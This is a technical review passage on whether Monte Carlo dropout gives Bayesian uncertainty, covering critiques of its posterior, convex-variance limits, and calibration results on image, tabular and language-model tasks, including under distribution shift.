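In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) compared dropout with a posterior that has an exact formula. Their model adds up ten bell-shaped functions at fixed positions, each multiplied by an unknown weight. They drew the true weights from the prior and gave every method the correct noise level, so any error had to come from the approximation.

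With ten weights, dropout can produce $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ functions. None of them was the true function, so the true function had probability zero under the dropout posterior. Le Folgoc and colleagues also measured the KL divergence from the exact posterior to each approximation. It was infinite for dropout and for a MAP estimate, 3.19 for a Gaussian with independent weights, and 0.84 for the best Gaussian that allowed correlations.

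These two results are less damaging than they look. Any finite collection of networks, including a deep ensemble or a thousand perfect draws from the posterior, gives the true function probability zero and has an infinite divergence on this measure. A large set of perfect draws would still give accurate averages, so these results do not distinguish useful collections from useless ones.

The positions of the points are a stronger argument. Training chooses one weight vector, and setting some of its entries to zero gives the other 1,023 points. Suppose the data determine two weights to be about 1 each, with small independent errors. The exact posterior is a narrow cloud around (1, 1). Dropout puts mass on (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the last three are far outside the cloud. The dropout posterior has several peaks whatever the shape of the true posterior, and more data can't bring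 them together unless the weights shrink to zero. Le Folgoc and colleagues are right to call these peaks an artefact, though supporters sometimes cite them as an advantage over a single Gaussian.

The critics' own interpretation of dropout closely resembles that of Nalisnick and colleagues, with masks drawn from a sparsity prior. They call the approximation naive and say that one could instead fit a keep probability for each weight. Critics and defenders thus largely agree about which model dropout implies, but disagree about whether its method of prediction should be called Bayesian.

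### Too much confidence between clusters of data

A network trained on two separate clusters of inputs should be less certain in the gap between them. Foong and colleagues prove that MC dropout cannot represent this added uncertainty in a fully connected ReLU network with one hidden layer and dropout on the hidden units but not on the inputs. The predictive variance of such a network is a convex function of the input, so the variance at a point between two inputs cannot exceed the larger of the variances at those inputs.

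The proof takes a few lines. Let $a_j(x)$ be the pre-activation of hidden unit $j$, which is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Without dropout on the inputs, it is not random. The masks on different units are independent, so the variance of the output is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_j \mathrm{Var}[w_j]\,\max(0,a_j(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b],$$

where $w_j$ is the masked outgoing weight of unit $j$ and $b$ is the output bias. Each squared term is convex in $x$, and a sum of convex functions with non-negative coefficients is convex. On the line between two inputs, the variance can therefore never exceed the larger of its values at the two ends. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, it is at most 0.1 everywhere between them.

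For example, a network with hidden units $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$, outgoing weights of 1 and a drop rate of 0.1 has output variance $0.09x^2$. If the training inputs are −1 and 1, this variance is zero at $x=0$, so the network is most confident in the middle of the gap between them.

The proof requires only that each unit's outgoing weights have finite variance and are independent of other units' weights. The result therefore still holds with a separate learned drop rate for every unit, a better prior or a better optimiser. If dropout also masks the inputs, a weaker result holds: the variance at the origin cannot exceed the largest variance among any set of points that surround it.

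Exact Bayesian linear regression also has convex variance, so convexity alone doesn't show that an approximation is wrong. Foong and colleagues therefore checked what the exact posterior of a network looks like. They trained networks with 50 hidden units on two clusters of points in two dimensions, and compared dropout with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and with a Gaussian process equivalent to an infinitely wide Bayesian network. Both references gave much higher uncertainty in the gap between the clusters than at the clusters. Dropout gave about the same uncertainty in both places, so the error comes from the approximation, not the model.

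Depth removes the restriction in principle. Foong and colleagues prove that a dropout network with two hidden layers and unmasked inputs can approximate any continuous mean function together with any continuous variance function arbitrarily closely on a bounded region. The construction is easiest to see with Gaussian weights. One unit in the last hidden layer computes the desired mean, and another computes the desired standard deviation. A nearly fixed weight carries the mean to the output, and a random weight with mean 0 and variance 1 multiplies the standard deviation.

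Applying dropout to the inputs can keep the standard deviation of a network's predictions from shrinking to zero, whatever the network's depth. Suppose a network has a single input and drops it with probability 0.1. When the input is dropped, the output cannot depend on its value. If the average prediction should be 0 for one input value and 1 for another, at least one of the two predictions must have a standard deviation of at least about 0.17, however much data the network has seen.

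The theorem about depth shows that a good approximation exists, but training may not find it. Foong and colleagues divided the standard deviation of the Gaussian process by that of dropout at 300 points on a line through the two clusters. In the gap between the clusters, dropout was often overconfident by a factor of about ten, and adding layers did not help. They also started variational training from parameters that already had the right uncertainty in the gap. Training removed that uncertainty, so the objective must be at least partly responsible for the overconfidence.

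*Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) reports a similar pattern in networks with two hidden layers of 32 units, trained on 15, 50 or 150 points from a smooth curve with a gap in the middle. A Gaussian process and a sampled Bayesian network both became less certain in the gap and outside the range of the data, while the spread of MC dropout's predictions stayed roughly constant everywhere. Combining dropout networks trained from different random starts gave the uncertainty a more Bayesian shape, because separately trained networks disagree most where data are scarce. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, since the dropout networks used ReLU units and the sampled network used tanh. Djupskås and colleagues say that fully rejecting the method would take further experiments.

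These are small regression problems, but the same weakness can affect active learning, a practical task in which a model chooses which examples people should label next. Foong and colleagues tested this on a ship-propulsion data set with 14 inputs. They started with five labelled examples and added the unlabelled example with the highest predictive variance, repeating this step 50 times. The table gives the test RMSE, which would be about 1 for a model that always predicted the average.

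| Hidden layers | Gaussian process, chosen examples | Gaussian process, random examples | Dropout, chosen examples | Dropout, random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, choosing examples by dropout uncertainty tripled the error compared with choosing at random. With three layers, it reduced the error by about a tenth, whereas choosing by the Gaussian process's uncertainty reduced that model's error by more than two thirds. Dropout kept selecting examples from clusters it had already sampled heavily, because its uncertainty there did not fall. Foong and colleagues picked this data set because they had already seen active learning fail on it, so the result does not show how common the problem is.

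### Good predictions from a poor posterior

The objections show that Gaussian dropout with a log-uniform prior is a form of regularisation, however it was originally derived. Bernoulli dropout has a well-defined objective, but with a fixed drop rate its spread is not the width of a posterior. Anyone who uses that spread to guide exploration or choose examples needs separate evidence that it works for the task.

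They settle much less about the predicted probabilities. In the one-weight model with 100 examples, dropout overstates the posterior standard deviation by a factor of three. But most of the uncertainty about a new label comes from label noise, which has variance 1, so the total predictive variance is 1.09 with dropout and 1.01 with the exact posterior. If new labels have mean 1 and variance 1, an interval of 1.96 predictive standard deviations on either side of the mean contains about 96 per cent of them with dropout and 95 per cent with the exact posterior. Whether the errors cancel or matter this little in a real classifier depends on the network, the drop rate and the data, so it has to be measured.

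## Whether the uncertainty is calibrated on familiar data

MC dropout runs the network many times for each prediction instead of once. On test data that resemble the training data, the extra passes are worthwhile only if they give better probabilities than the same network with dropout turned off, before or after recalibration, or probabilities nearly as good as a deep ensemble's with less training. Recent studies each cover only part of this comparison.

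### A test with known probabilities

On real data nobody knows the true probability of a label for a given input, so ECE can only compare groups of predictions. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) avoided this problem in *Calibrated and uncertain?* by generating their own data. They drew points in a plane for two classes, using random angles and a different gamma distribution of distances from the centre for each class. The classes overlap so much that a perfect classifier would be right only about 74 per cent of the time.

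Their MC dropout network had three hidden layers of 200 ReLU units, a drop rate of 0.3 and 200 masks at test time. They compared it with five other methods, including an ensemble of 20 networks and a Gaussian process, on two data sets. All six methods gave fairly accurate probabilities for most of the test data and improved as the training set grew from 250 to 10,000 points. The method that performed best varied with the metric and the data set. On one data set, the neural networks were overconfident when they predicted probabilities near 1.

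This result is reassuring about MC dropout, but it is little evidence about the effect of the masks. The study had no baseline of one network without masks, so we can't tell whether averaging improved anything. The training procedure also favoured good calibration, because Grefsrud and colleagues stopped training early and kept the run with the lowest validation loss out of 20.

### Why averaging usually lowers confidence

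Suppose a network's logit for class A over class B is 5 under half of the masks and 1 under the other half. The corresponding probabilities of class A are 0.993 and 0.731, which MC dropout averages to 0.86. If the masks apply only to the last hidden layer, the usual test-time network computes the average logit, 3, and gives class A a probability of 0.95. MC dropout's probability is lower because the curve from logits to probabilities flattens near 1, so lowering the logit by 2 reduces the probability more than raising it by 2 increases it.

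For Gaussian noise with variance $s^2$ around an average logit $m$, an approximation due to David MacKay is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{sigmoid}(\text{logit})\big] \approx \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right).$$

So averaging works like temperature scaling, with a temperature that depends on the input and is always above 1. It can correct overconfidence but not underconfidence. In the example above, averaging lowers the network's confidence in class A from 95 per cent to 86 per cent, which is correct if 86 per cent of such inputs belong to class A. If 99 per cent do, the network was already underconfident, and averaging widens the gap from 4 points to 13.

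There are exceptions when there are many classes. If the most likely class has a probability of only 0.2, it sits on the lower part of the curve, where noise in its logit raises its average probability instead of lowering it. For example, moving that logit up or down by 1 with equal probability raises the average from 0.2 to 0.24.

By Jensen's inequality, the NLL of the averaged prediction is also never higher than the average NLL of the separate masked passes. But the network may have a lower NLL than either with its masks off.

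Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking*, tried masking the final-layer weights of an ordinarily trained network at test time. Confidence fell, but at higher masking rates accuracy fell too, so they applied the masks during training instead. Their method freezes the feature layers, replaces the final layer with a small two-layer classifier, and trains this classifier with a new Bernoulli mask on its weights in each epoch. The keep probability starts at 0.5 and changes with the gap between confidence and accuracy on the training set. The method uses no masks at test time, so it trains a single deterministic network and is not a form of MC dropout.

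Ni and colleagues reduced the expected calibration error of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 17.85 to 1.44 per cent. However, Guo and colleagues had achieved about the same reduction with temperature scaling alone, on the same data and a network of the same depth. Ni and colleagues don't compare their method with temperature scaling, MC dropout or an ensemble.

It is also unclear how much the masks contributed. In a step-by-step test on CIFAR-100, retraining with masks reduced the ECE only from 16.04 to 13.11 per cent. Blocking gradient updates to the masked weights as well reduced it to 2.94 per cent. This is puzzling, because a mask that multiplies a weight in the forward pass already makes that weight's gradient zero. Perhaps the earlier version applied the mask differently. Either way, most of the improvement came from something other than random masking.

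### Raw averages and recalibrated ones

In *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration*, Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025) measured how much miscalibration remained in averaged MC dropout predictions. They used two pretrained image networks, BiT and CoAtNet, as fixed feature extractors and trained a classifier with dropout on top. They tested on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100 with either its 100 classes or 20 broader ones, and repeated everything 30 times with new random splits.

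Gharoun and colleagues recalibrated the averaged probabilities with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function from predicted probabilities to outcomes. For example, if predictions of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have the outcomes 0, 1, 0 and 1, the middle two outcomes are in decreasing order, so the method replaces both with their average and gives 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. They fitted one such function per class on held-out images and rescaled the results to add up to 1. For comparison, they trained networks with focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently.

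| Data | Feature network | Accuracy of raw average | ECE, raw average | ECE, focal loss | ECE, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BiT | 91.3% | 6.56% | 0.61% | 0.53% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 classes | BiT | 78.8% | 9.72% | 3.57% | 1.96% |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | BiT | 68.1% | 15.95% | 6.61% | 3.89% |
| CIFAR-10 | CoAtNet | 93.1% | 2.80% | 2.26% | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 classes | CoAtNet | 80.2% | 23.20% | 8.75% | 2.18% |
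| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | CoAtNet | 71.6% | 13.82% | 14.91% | 2.77% |

In every row, isotonic regression cut the ECE to a quarter or less, improved the Brier score and left accuracy almost unchanged. Focal loss was less reliable, and with BiT on the 100-class task it reduced accuracy to 53.4 per cent. So recalibration was still useful after averaging over masks. But, as in the synthetic experiment, the comparison did not include the network with its masks off, so we don't know whether the averages were better or worse calibrated than a single prediction.

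One row of the table shows that the averages were sometimes underconfident. With CoAtNet and 20 classes, accuracy was 80.2 per cent. If a classifier is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, which here could be at most 19.8 per cent. The actual ECE was 23.2 per cent, so the classifier must have been underconfident in some bins, where more averaging would not help.

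Recalibrating dropout is not a new idea. In 2020, Max-Heinrich Laves and colleagues found that MC dropout systematically underestimated its errors in medical-imaging regression tasks, and corrected this by multiplying every predicted standard deviation by the same number $s$. If the errors are Gaussian, the value that minimises NLL on $n$ held-out examples is

$$s^2 = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{(y_i-\hat\mu_i)^2}{\hat v_i},$$

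where $\hat\mu_i$ and $\hat v_i$ are the predictive mean and variance. If errors are typically twice as large as the predicted standard deviation, $s = 2$. Laves and colleagues also adapted temperature scaling to MC dropout classifiers.

The order of the steps matters when combining dropout averaging with temperature scaling. Suppose the network whose logit was 5 or 1 is 86 per cent accurate on such inputs. With the masks off, a temperature of 1.64 lowers its confidence from 0.95 to 0.86. But if an engineer keeps that temperature and then switches the masks on, the averaged probability falls to 0.80, and the classifier becomes underconfident because both steps have lowered its confidence. Fitting the temperature to the averaged predictions avoids this.

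### Using the uncertainty to find errors

People often use MC dropout to decide which predictions a person should check. This requires the uncertainty to be higher on wrong predictions than on right ones, which calibration does not guarantee. For instance, multiplying every standard deviation by $s$ can fix a regression model's calibration, but it does not change how the predictions rank by uncertainty.

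Gharoun and colleagues compute the entropy of each averaged prediction, scale it to run from 0 to 1, and call the prediction certain if it falls below a threshold. At a strict threshold of 0.2, the rate of confident errors for the raw averages was 0.045 per cent on CIFAR-10 with BiT and 0.055 per cent on the 20-class task with CoAtNet. These rates were low mainly because the classifiers were seldom confident, with only 40 and 6.6 per cent of predictions, respectively, both correct and certain.

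Their own method is meant to lower confidence only where an error is likely. For each test image, it finds the 20 most similar images in a held-out set and uses the network's performance on them to list the plausible labels. If the list contains only the predicted label, the method applies ordinary isotonic regression. Otherwise it moves the probabilities towards uniform. This deliberately worsens calibration. On CIFAR-10 with BiT, the ECE was 3.59 per cent, compared with 0.53 per cent for isotonic regression alone. The method flagged 14.5 per cent of the images as suspect. The network's accuracy was 67 per cent on these and 95 per cent on the rest, so errors were far more common in the suspect group, but most of the predictions that lost confidence were correct.

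These tests use the entropy of the average prediction, but a single network's prediction also has an entropy. MC dropout adds the spread across masks. In the synthetic experiment, Grefsrud and colleagues found that every method's standard deviation was roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\nu(1-\nu)}$, where $\nu$ is the predicted probability. If that held exactly, ranking predictions by their spread would give the same order as ranking them by how close $\nu$ is to 0.5. The spread could therefore add little to the predicted probability on this data. The constant of proportionality also differed between methods, so a standard deviation of 0.1 means different things for different methods.

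### Dropout in language models

Developers usually pretrain large language models without dropout. The models are trained on most of their text only once, so they have little chance to overfit. In 2025, Houjun Liu, John Bauer and Christopher Manning pretrained BERT and Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, for one epoch at several drop rates. The models trained without dropout did better on later tasks.

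This is a problem for MC dropout because Gal and Ghahramani's derivation assumes that the network was trained with dropout masks. That training fits the weights so that the network predicts well with units missing. If a model was trained without dropout, turning masks on at test time samples networks that were never fitted to the data. Their disagreement measures how badly the masks damage the model, and there is no reason to treat it as posterior uncertainty.

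Researchers can still introduce masks during fine-tuning. A common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each pretrained weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-8 adapter amounts to a layer of eight linear units and trains 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million.

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, put a unit-selection variable on each of these eight units:

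$$\Delta W = \sum_{j=1}^{8} \xi_j\, b_j a_j ,$$

where $b_j$ and $a_j$ are the learned column and row that belong to unit $j$. The masks are Bernoulli variables in both the prior and the variational posterior. The prior keep probability is a fixed constant, and each unit learns its own posterior keep probability $\theta_j$. Training uses the same continuous relaxation as Concrete Dropout, but prediction averages over ten sets of sampled masks. Since the prior is fixed, the entropy of the masks remains in the objective, and $\theta$ need not end at 0 or 1 as it does in Guenter and Sideris's method. The weights $a_j$ and $b_j$ are point estimates.

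They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on six sets of multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, each with 640 to 9,427 training examples. The table gives averages over the six sets. The Laplace method fits a Gaussian around the trained adapter weights, and BLoB learns Gaussian noise for half of those weights during training.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
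|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 85.1% | 12.1% | 0.73 |
| MC dropout | 85.2% | 11.2% | 0.67 |
| Deep ensemble | 85.8% | 10.2% | 0.56 |
| Laplace | 84.5% | 5.5% | 0.78 |
| BLoB | 84.5% | 4.7% | 0.43 |
| Learned masks, one pass with each mask set to $\theta$ | 85.1% | 7.4% | 0.47 |
| Learned masks, average of ten passes | 85.1% | 4.1% | 0.43 |

MC dropout was slightly better calibrated than plain LoRA, and the ensemble was slightly better than MC dropout, but all three remained badly overconfident. The pattern was the same on the older Llama2-7B, where the average ECE was 19.7 per cent for LoRA with weight decay, 18.5 for MC dropout, 17.7 for the ensemble and 4.3 for the learned masks. Laplace had the third-lowest ECE of the six methods but the worst NLL, which is another reason not to rely on ECE alone.

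The last two rows give the most direct evidence about mask averaging, since they compare two ways of predicting with the same kind of trained adapter. Averaging reduced the ECE from 7.4 to 4.1 per cent. It helped most on the smallest training set, where the ECE fell from 14.0 to 7.8 per cent and the NLL from 0.73 to 0.58. On the three largest training sets the ECE also fell, but the NLL was 0.01 higher each time, which is within the variation between runs. Prediction with averaging took four to eight times as long as with plain LoRA.

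Bernoulli masks do not seem to be essential, since BLoB did nearly as well with Gaussian noise and averaging improved its ECE by a similar amount. On TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answers, Zhang and colleagues measured confidence by the agreement between sampled answers. A correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one with probability 0.821 for learned masks and 0.819 for BLoB. BLoB had the lower ECE, at 4.5 per cent against 5.2 per cent.

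The experiments don't include temperature scaling. Plain LoRA was overconfident on all six data sets, and a single temperature can often correct this, so the comparison doesn't show that learned masks are better than recalibration. The paper also doesn't state the drop rate of its MC dropout baseline.

### Other noise inside transformers

Salem and Kim (2025), in *Likelihood-guided Regularization in Attention Based Models*, learn masks for the individual weights of vision transformers, which classify images. Each mask is binary, so it is a Bernoulli variable once its probability is known. That probability depends on an estimate of how the mask changes the likelihood, which is similar to the benefit of a unit in Guenter and Sideris's method. It also depends on the mask probabilities in the next layer, whereas the probabilities in the adapters are independent. Physicists use this kind of coupling,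 called an Ising model, to describe neighbouring magnets.

One comparison of Ising masks with ordinary dropout and DropConnect used four image data sets and between 250 and 18,000 training images. Judging by calibration curves and the entropy of predictions, dropout was often very confident even when it was wrong. The Ising masks were underconfident on simple images and were best calibrated on harder images with little training data. I would not put much weight on the CIFAR-100 results, because dropout's accuracy there jumped from 13 per cent with 5,000 training images to 77 per cent with 15,000, which is higher than its accuracy on the much easier CIFAR-10.

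*Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (Ruffenach, 2026) uses Gaussian noise instead of masks. The units in part of each transformer block draw their values from distributions that depend on the input. In a small comparison with 2,000 examples, the noise lowered the ECE from 0.060 to 0.044. It also raised next-word accuracy from 15.3 to 17.5 per cent, so the model with noise may have been better calibrated simply because it fitted the text better.

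### How much the drop rate explains

The studies support a modest benefit from averaging when a network is overconfident, but much of the miscalibration often remains. Their results differ on how much the drop rate matters. Grefsrud and colleagues tried rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and found almost no difference except in their smallest networks, which had a single hidden layer of 20 units and became less accurate and less well calibrated at higher rates.

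Layer width may explain part of this. Suppose $n$ units contribute equally to a logit of 4. The masks then give the logit a variance of $\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{16}{n}$, where $p$ is the drop rate. By MacKay's approximation, raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the averaged probability from 0.981 to 0.970 with 20 units, but only from 0.982 to 0.981 with 200, because the effects of many masks largely cancel in a wide layer. Real units contribute unequally, and noise in several layers adds up, so the drop rate can matter more in practice.

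The drop rate mattered a great deal in the vision transformers. With 15,000 CIFAR-10 training images, raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 cut DropConnect's accuracy from 66 to 48 per cent and dropout's from 59 to 55 per cent. On simple images, the higher rate also made DropConnect underconfident, while at the lower rate its calibration was similar to dropout's. Some disagreements about whether random masks make a network overconfident or underconfident could therefore come from differences in the drop rate.

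Tuning a fixed rate doesn't seem to fully explain the advantage of learned masks. Zhang and colleagues also trained adapters with a fixed number of their eight units switched off at random, and averaged over ten masks at test time as before. Heavy masking reduced accuracy on two data sets and slightly raised it on a third. The best number of masked units differed between tasks, but even with the best number for each, this method did worse than learned masks. However, this experiment masked the adapter's units, and the MC dropout baseline in the main comparison may still have had a poorly chosen rate.

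An engineer needs held-out labels to tune the drop rate for calibration. They could use the same labels to fit a temperature for the network with dropout turned off, which adds no forward passes at test time. A tuned MC dropout network should have to outperform this baseline on familiar data.

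## Whether calibration holds up under distribution shift

On familiar data, a temperature fitted to held-out labels is hard to improve on, but it stays fixed when the inputs change. Suppose a two-class network typically gives its chosen class a logit of 5 on clean photographs and is right 95 per cent of the time. A temperature of 1.7 makes its confidence match its accuracy. On blurred photographs, the typical logit drops to 4 and the accuracy to 70 per cent. With the old temperature, the network is still 91 per cent confident, and it would need a temperature of 4.7 to bring its confidence down to its accuracy.

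Averaging over masks could do better, because its effective temperature depends on how much the logit varies across masks for each input. By MacKay's approximation, the standard deviation of the logit across masks would have to rise from about 2.2 on the clean photographs to about 7.4 on the blurred ones for confidence to match accuracy on both. Dropout training uses only clean photographs, so nothing guarantees a rise of that size.

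### The 2019 benchmark

Later work still uses the comparison by Ovadia and colleagues as its baseline. They trained 20-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer ones on ImageNet, then tested them on 80 corrupted versions of each test set. MC dropout averaged predictions over 128 sets of masks, and each ensemble had ten networks. They also trained a model to predict clicks from 37 million examples of online advertising, and simulated shift by replacing categories in the data with random ones.

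The table gives medians and upper quartiles over the shifted test sets. The Brier scores are not divided by the number of classes.

| Data | Score | Plain network | Temperature scaling | MC dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ECE, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | ECE, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.110 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brier, median | 0.425 | 0.392 | 0.349 | 0.299 |
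| ImageNet | ECE, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet | ECE, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.053 |
| ImageNet | Brier, median | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.754 | 0.667 |
| Advertising | ECE, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.085 | 0.100 |
| Advertising | ECE, upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.116 | 0.141 |
| Advertising | Brier, median | 0.385 | 0.391 | 0.373 | 0.366 |

Dropout had a lower ECE than temperature scaling in every row, but on CIFAR-10 the two were almost equal at the upper quartile, where the ensemble had a much lower ECE than either. The benchmark did not include dropout averages with a temperature fitted to them, which might have done better than either method alone.

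The ensemble's advantage on images did not come from having more parameters. Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks, and neither accuracy nor calibration improved at medium or high shift. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger one.

The advertising data are an exception, because temperature scaling gave worse calibration than no correction and dropout had the best ECE. Dropout also overtook the ensemble on the Brier score once more than 60 per cent of the categories were random.

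On text, the networks learned to classify posts into ten discussion topics and then received posts on ten others, for which no answer could be right. Only the ensemble was consistently less certain about the new topics. Dropout separated familiar from unfamiliar posts better than the plain network, while temperature scaling hardly raised uncertainty on the new topics. A test on bacterial DNA was harder still, and when it included unfamiliar bacteria, even the best method, an ensemble, was right on less than 65 per cent of the sequences for which its confidence was at least 0.9.

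Results from 2026 are mostly consistent with this. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, one model's ECE under heavy simulated cloud was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. Ensembles helped only partly. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) again ranks deep ensembles first on CIFAR-10-C at the highest corruption intensity, with MC dropout ahead of a single network.

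The ranking is less clear in regression. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) reports that MC dropout and deep ensembles tied on calibration under shift in tabular data, although the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty rose more. A larger rise in uncertainty under shift therefore does not always mean better calibration.

### Masks in the early layers

Dropout applied only near the output misses uncertainty about the earlier features, which a corruption may already have distorted. Ovadia and colleagues found that on corrupted CIFAR-10, dropout before the last layer gave a median ECE of 0.136, worse than the plain network's 0.127. On ImageNet it gave 0.071, about the same as temperature scaling.

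Doyle (2025), in *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks*, measured the contributions of early and late masks separately. A twin network estimates how much a treatment would change a person's outcome. A shared encoder turns the person's data into features, and two heads predict the outcome with and without treatment. By the law of total variance, the variance across masks splits into an encoder part and a head part:

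$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat y] = \mathrm{Var}_{e}\big(\mathbb{E}_{d}[\hat y \mid e]\big) + \mathbb{E}_{e}\big(\mathrm{Var}_{d}[\hat y \mid e]\big),$$

where $e$ stands for the encoder's masks and $d$ for the heads' masks. Doyle estimated the parts by switching on dropout in only one place at a time. On one of the data sets, their sum matched the total variance almost perfectly.

Doyle generated three data sets, so the true effect of treatment was known for every case. The table gives the rank correlation between variance and error. It is 1 if sorting cases by variance also sorts them by error, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

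| Shift | All masks | Encoder masks only | Head masks only | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.45 | 0.53 | −0.05 | 0.83 |
| Moderate | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Mild | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

Under strong shift, the encoder masks carried all the useful information, which fits the poor results for last-layer dropout. The ensemble ranked errors much better than dropout under strong shift, but was almost useless under moderate and mild shift. Doyle suggests that in those two cases the ensemble's five networks converged on nearly the same function, so their disagreement did not track the errors they shared. Dropout adds noise even when separately trained networks would agree.

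The three data sets also use different formulas for the outcome and the treatment effect, and these differences, rather than the strength of the shift, may have reversed the ranking. I would want results for several strengths of shift on one data set before relying on dropout for mild shifts.

A good ranking does not guarantee calibration. The raw dropout intervals had an expected calibration error of 0.104 under strong shift and 0.130 under mild shift. Conformal adjustment, which changes the width of the intervals until they contain the right share of held-out cases, reduced these errors to 0.005 and 0.022. But its guarantee holds only if the held-out cases come from the same distribution as the new ones, and such cases may not be available after an unexpected shift.

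### Noise that imitates corruption

Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks*, explain why random masks can help with blurred or noisy images in a way that does not depend on the quality of the posterior. Multiplying units by noise during training has an effect like corrupting the inputs, so the network learns to tolerate similar corruption. Bouthillier and colleagues had already described ordinary dropout as a kind of data augmentation in 2015.

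Let $h_l$ be the outputs of layer $l$ on a clean image, and let $\delta_l$ be the change in those outputs when the image is corrupted. To first order, the change passes from one layer to the next as

$$\delta_l \approx (\delta_{l-1}W_l)\circ f'(h_{l-1}W_l),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry and $f'$ is the slope of the activation function. Multiplicative noise $\xi$ on the units of layer $l-1$ also changes their outputs, by $h_{l-1}\circ(\xi-1)$. The two changes are equal, and so have the same effect on every later layer, if for each unit $j$

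$$\xi_j = 1 + \frac{\delta_{l-1,j}}{h_{l-1,j}} .$$

A light blur might change the outputs of the same three units from 0.4, 1.0 and 0.6 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. Multiplying the original outputs by noise values of 1.25, 0.7 and 1 has the same effect. For a blur twice as strong, the noise values are 1.5, 0.4 and 1. Whether training covers these cases depends on the scale of the noise. For three independent Gaussian variables, 99 per cent of draws have a squared distance from the mean of at most 11.3, where distance is measured in standard deviations.

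| Corruption | Squared distance, noise scale 0.16 | Squared distance, noise scale 0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| Light blur | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Strong blur | 23.8 | 6.0 |

Both noise scales cover the light blur, but only the larger one covers the strong blur.

Training then makes the network less sensitive to such changes. If the noise has mean 1 and variance $\sigma^2$, and $L$ is the loss as a function of the outputs of one layer, the average loss is approximately

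$$\mathbb{E}[L(h\circ\xi)] \approx L(h) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_j h_j^2\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial h_j^2}.$$

The second term penalises weights that give the loss high curvature with respect to an active unit's output. Doubling the noise scale quadruples this penalty.

Multiplicative noise can't always imitate a corruption, though. A ReLU unit that outputs zero on the clean image still outputs zero when multiplied by any noise. If a corruption switches that unit on, noise on the unit can't reproduce the change, although noise in earlier layers sometimes can. Trinh and colleagues put noise in every layer, partly because activation functions such as ReLU weaken a change as it passes through the network.

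Trinh and colleagues compared two copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Both had point estimates of the weights and a learned Gaussian $q$ over the noise, but the standard deviations of the noise started at about 0.16 in one and 0.32 in the other. The second network still had more noise at the end of training. For one test image, they plotted the last layer's outputs under random noise and compared them with the average outputs for 95 corrupted versions of the image. The outputs for most mild corruptions fell within the spread of both networks, but those for many severe corruptions fell only within the spread of the noisier network. That network also had a lower NLL on clean images and at every level of corruption, averaged over 25 runs.

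They then worked in reverse, starting from a given draw of the noise and using gradient descent to search for a small change to the image that would produce the same output without the noise. Each network coped well with image changes derived from its own noise, as expected after training on that noise. More usefully, the network with more noise handled the other network's image changes better than the other network handled its changes. Trinh and colleagues call this a proof of concept that needs more experiments.

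### More noise than the posterior calls for

Variational inference does not keep the noise large. Trinh and colleagues observed that the entropy of $q$ tended to fall during ordinary training. They therefore added a reward for entropy to the ELBO:

$$\mathcal{L}_\gamma = \mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D\mid W,\xi)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\xi)\,\|\,p(\xi)\big) + \log p(W) + \gamma H[q].$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is the usual objective. With a positive $\gamma$, the target is no longer the posterior but a flattened version of it, proportional to

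$$\big[p(D\mid W,\xi)\,p(W,\xi)\big]^{1/(\gamma+1)} .$$

Researchers call a flattened posterior a hot posterior. Flattening a Gaussian posterior over the noise multiplies its variance by $\gamma+1$, so $\gamma = 3$ doubles the standard deviation, for example from 0.16 to 0.32.

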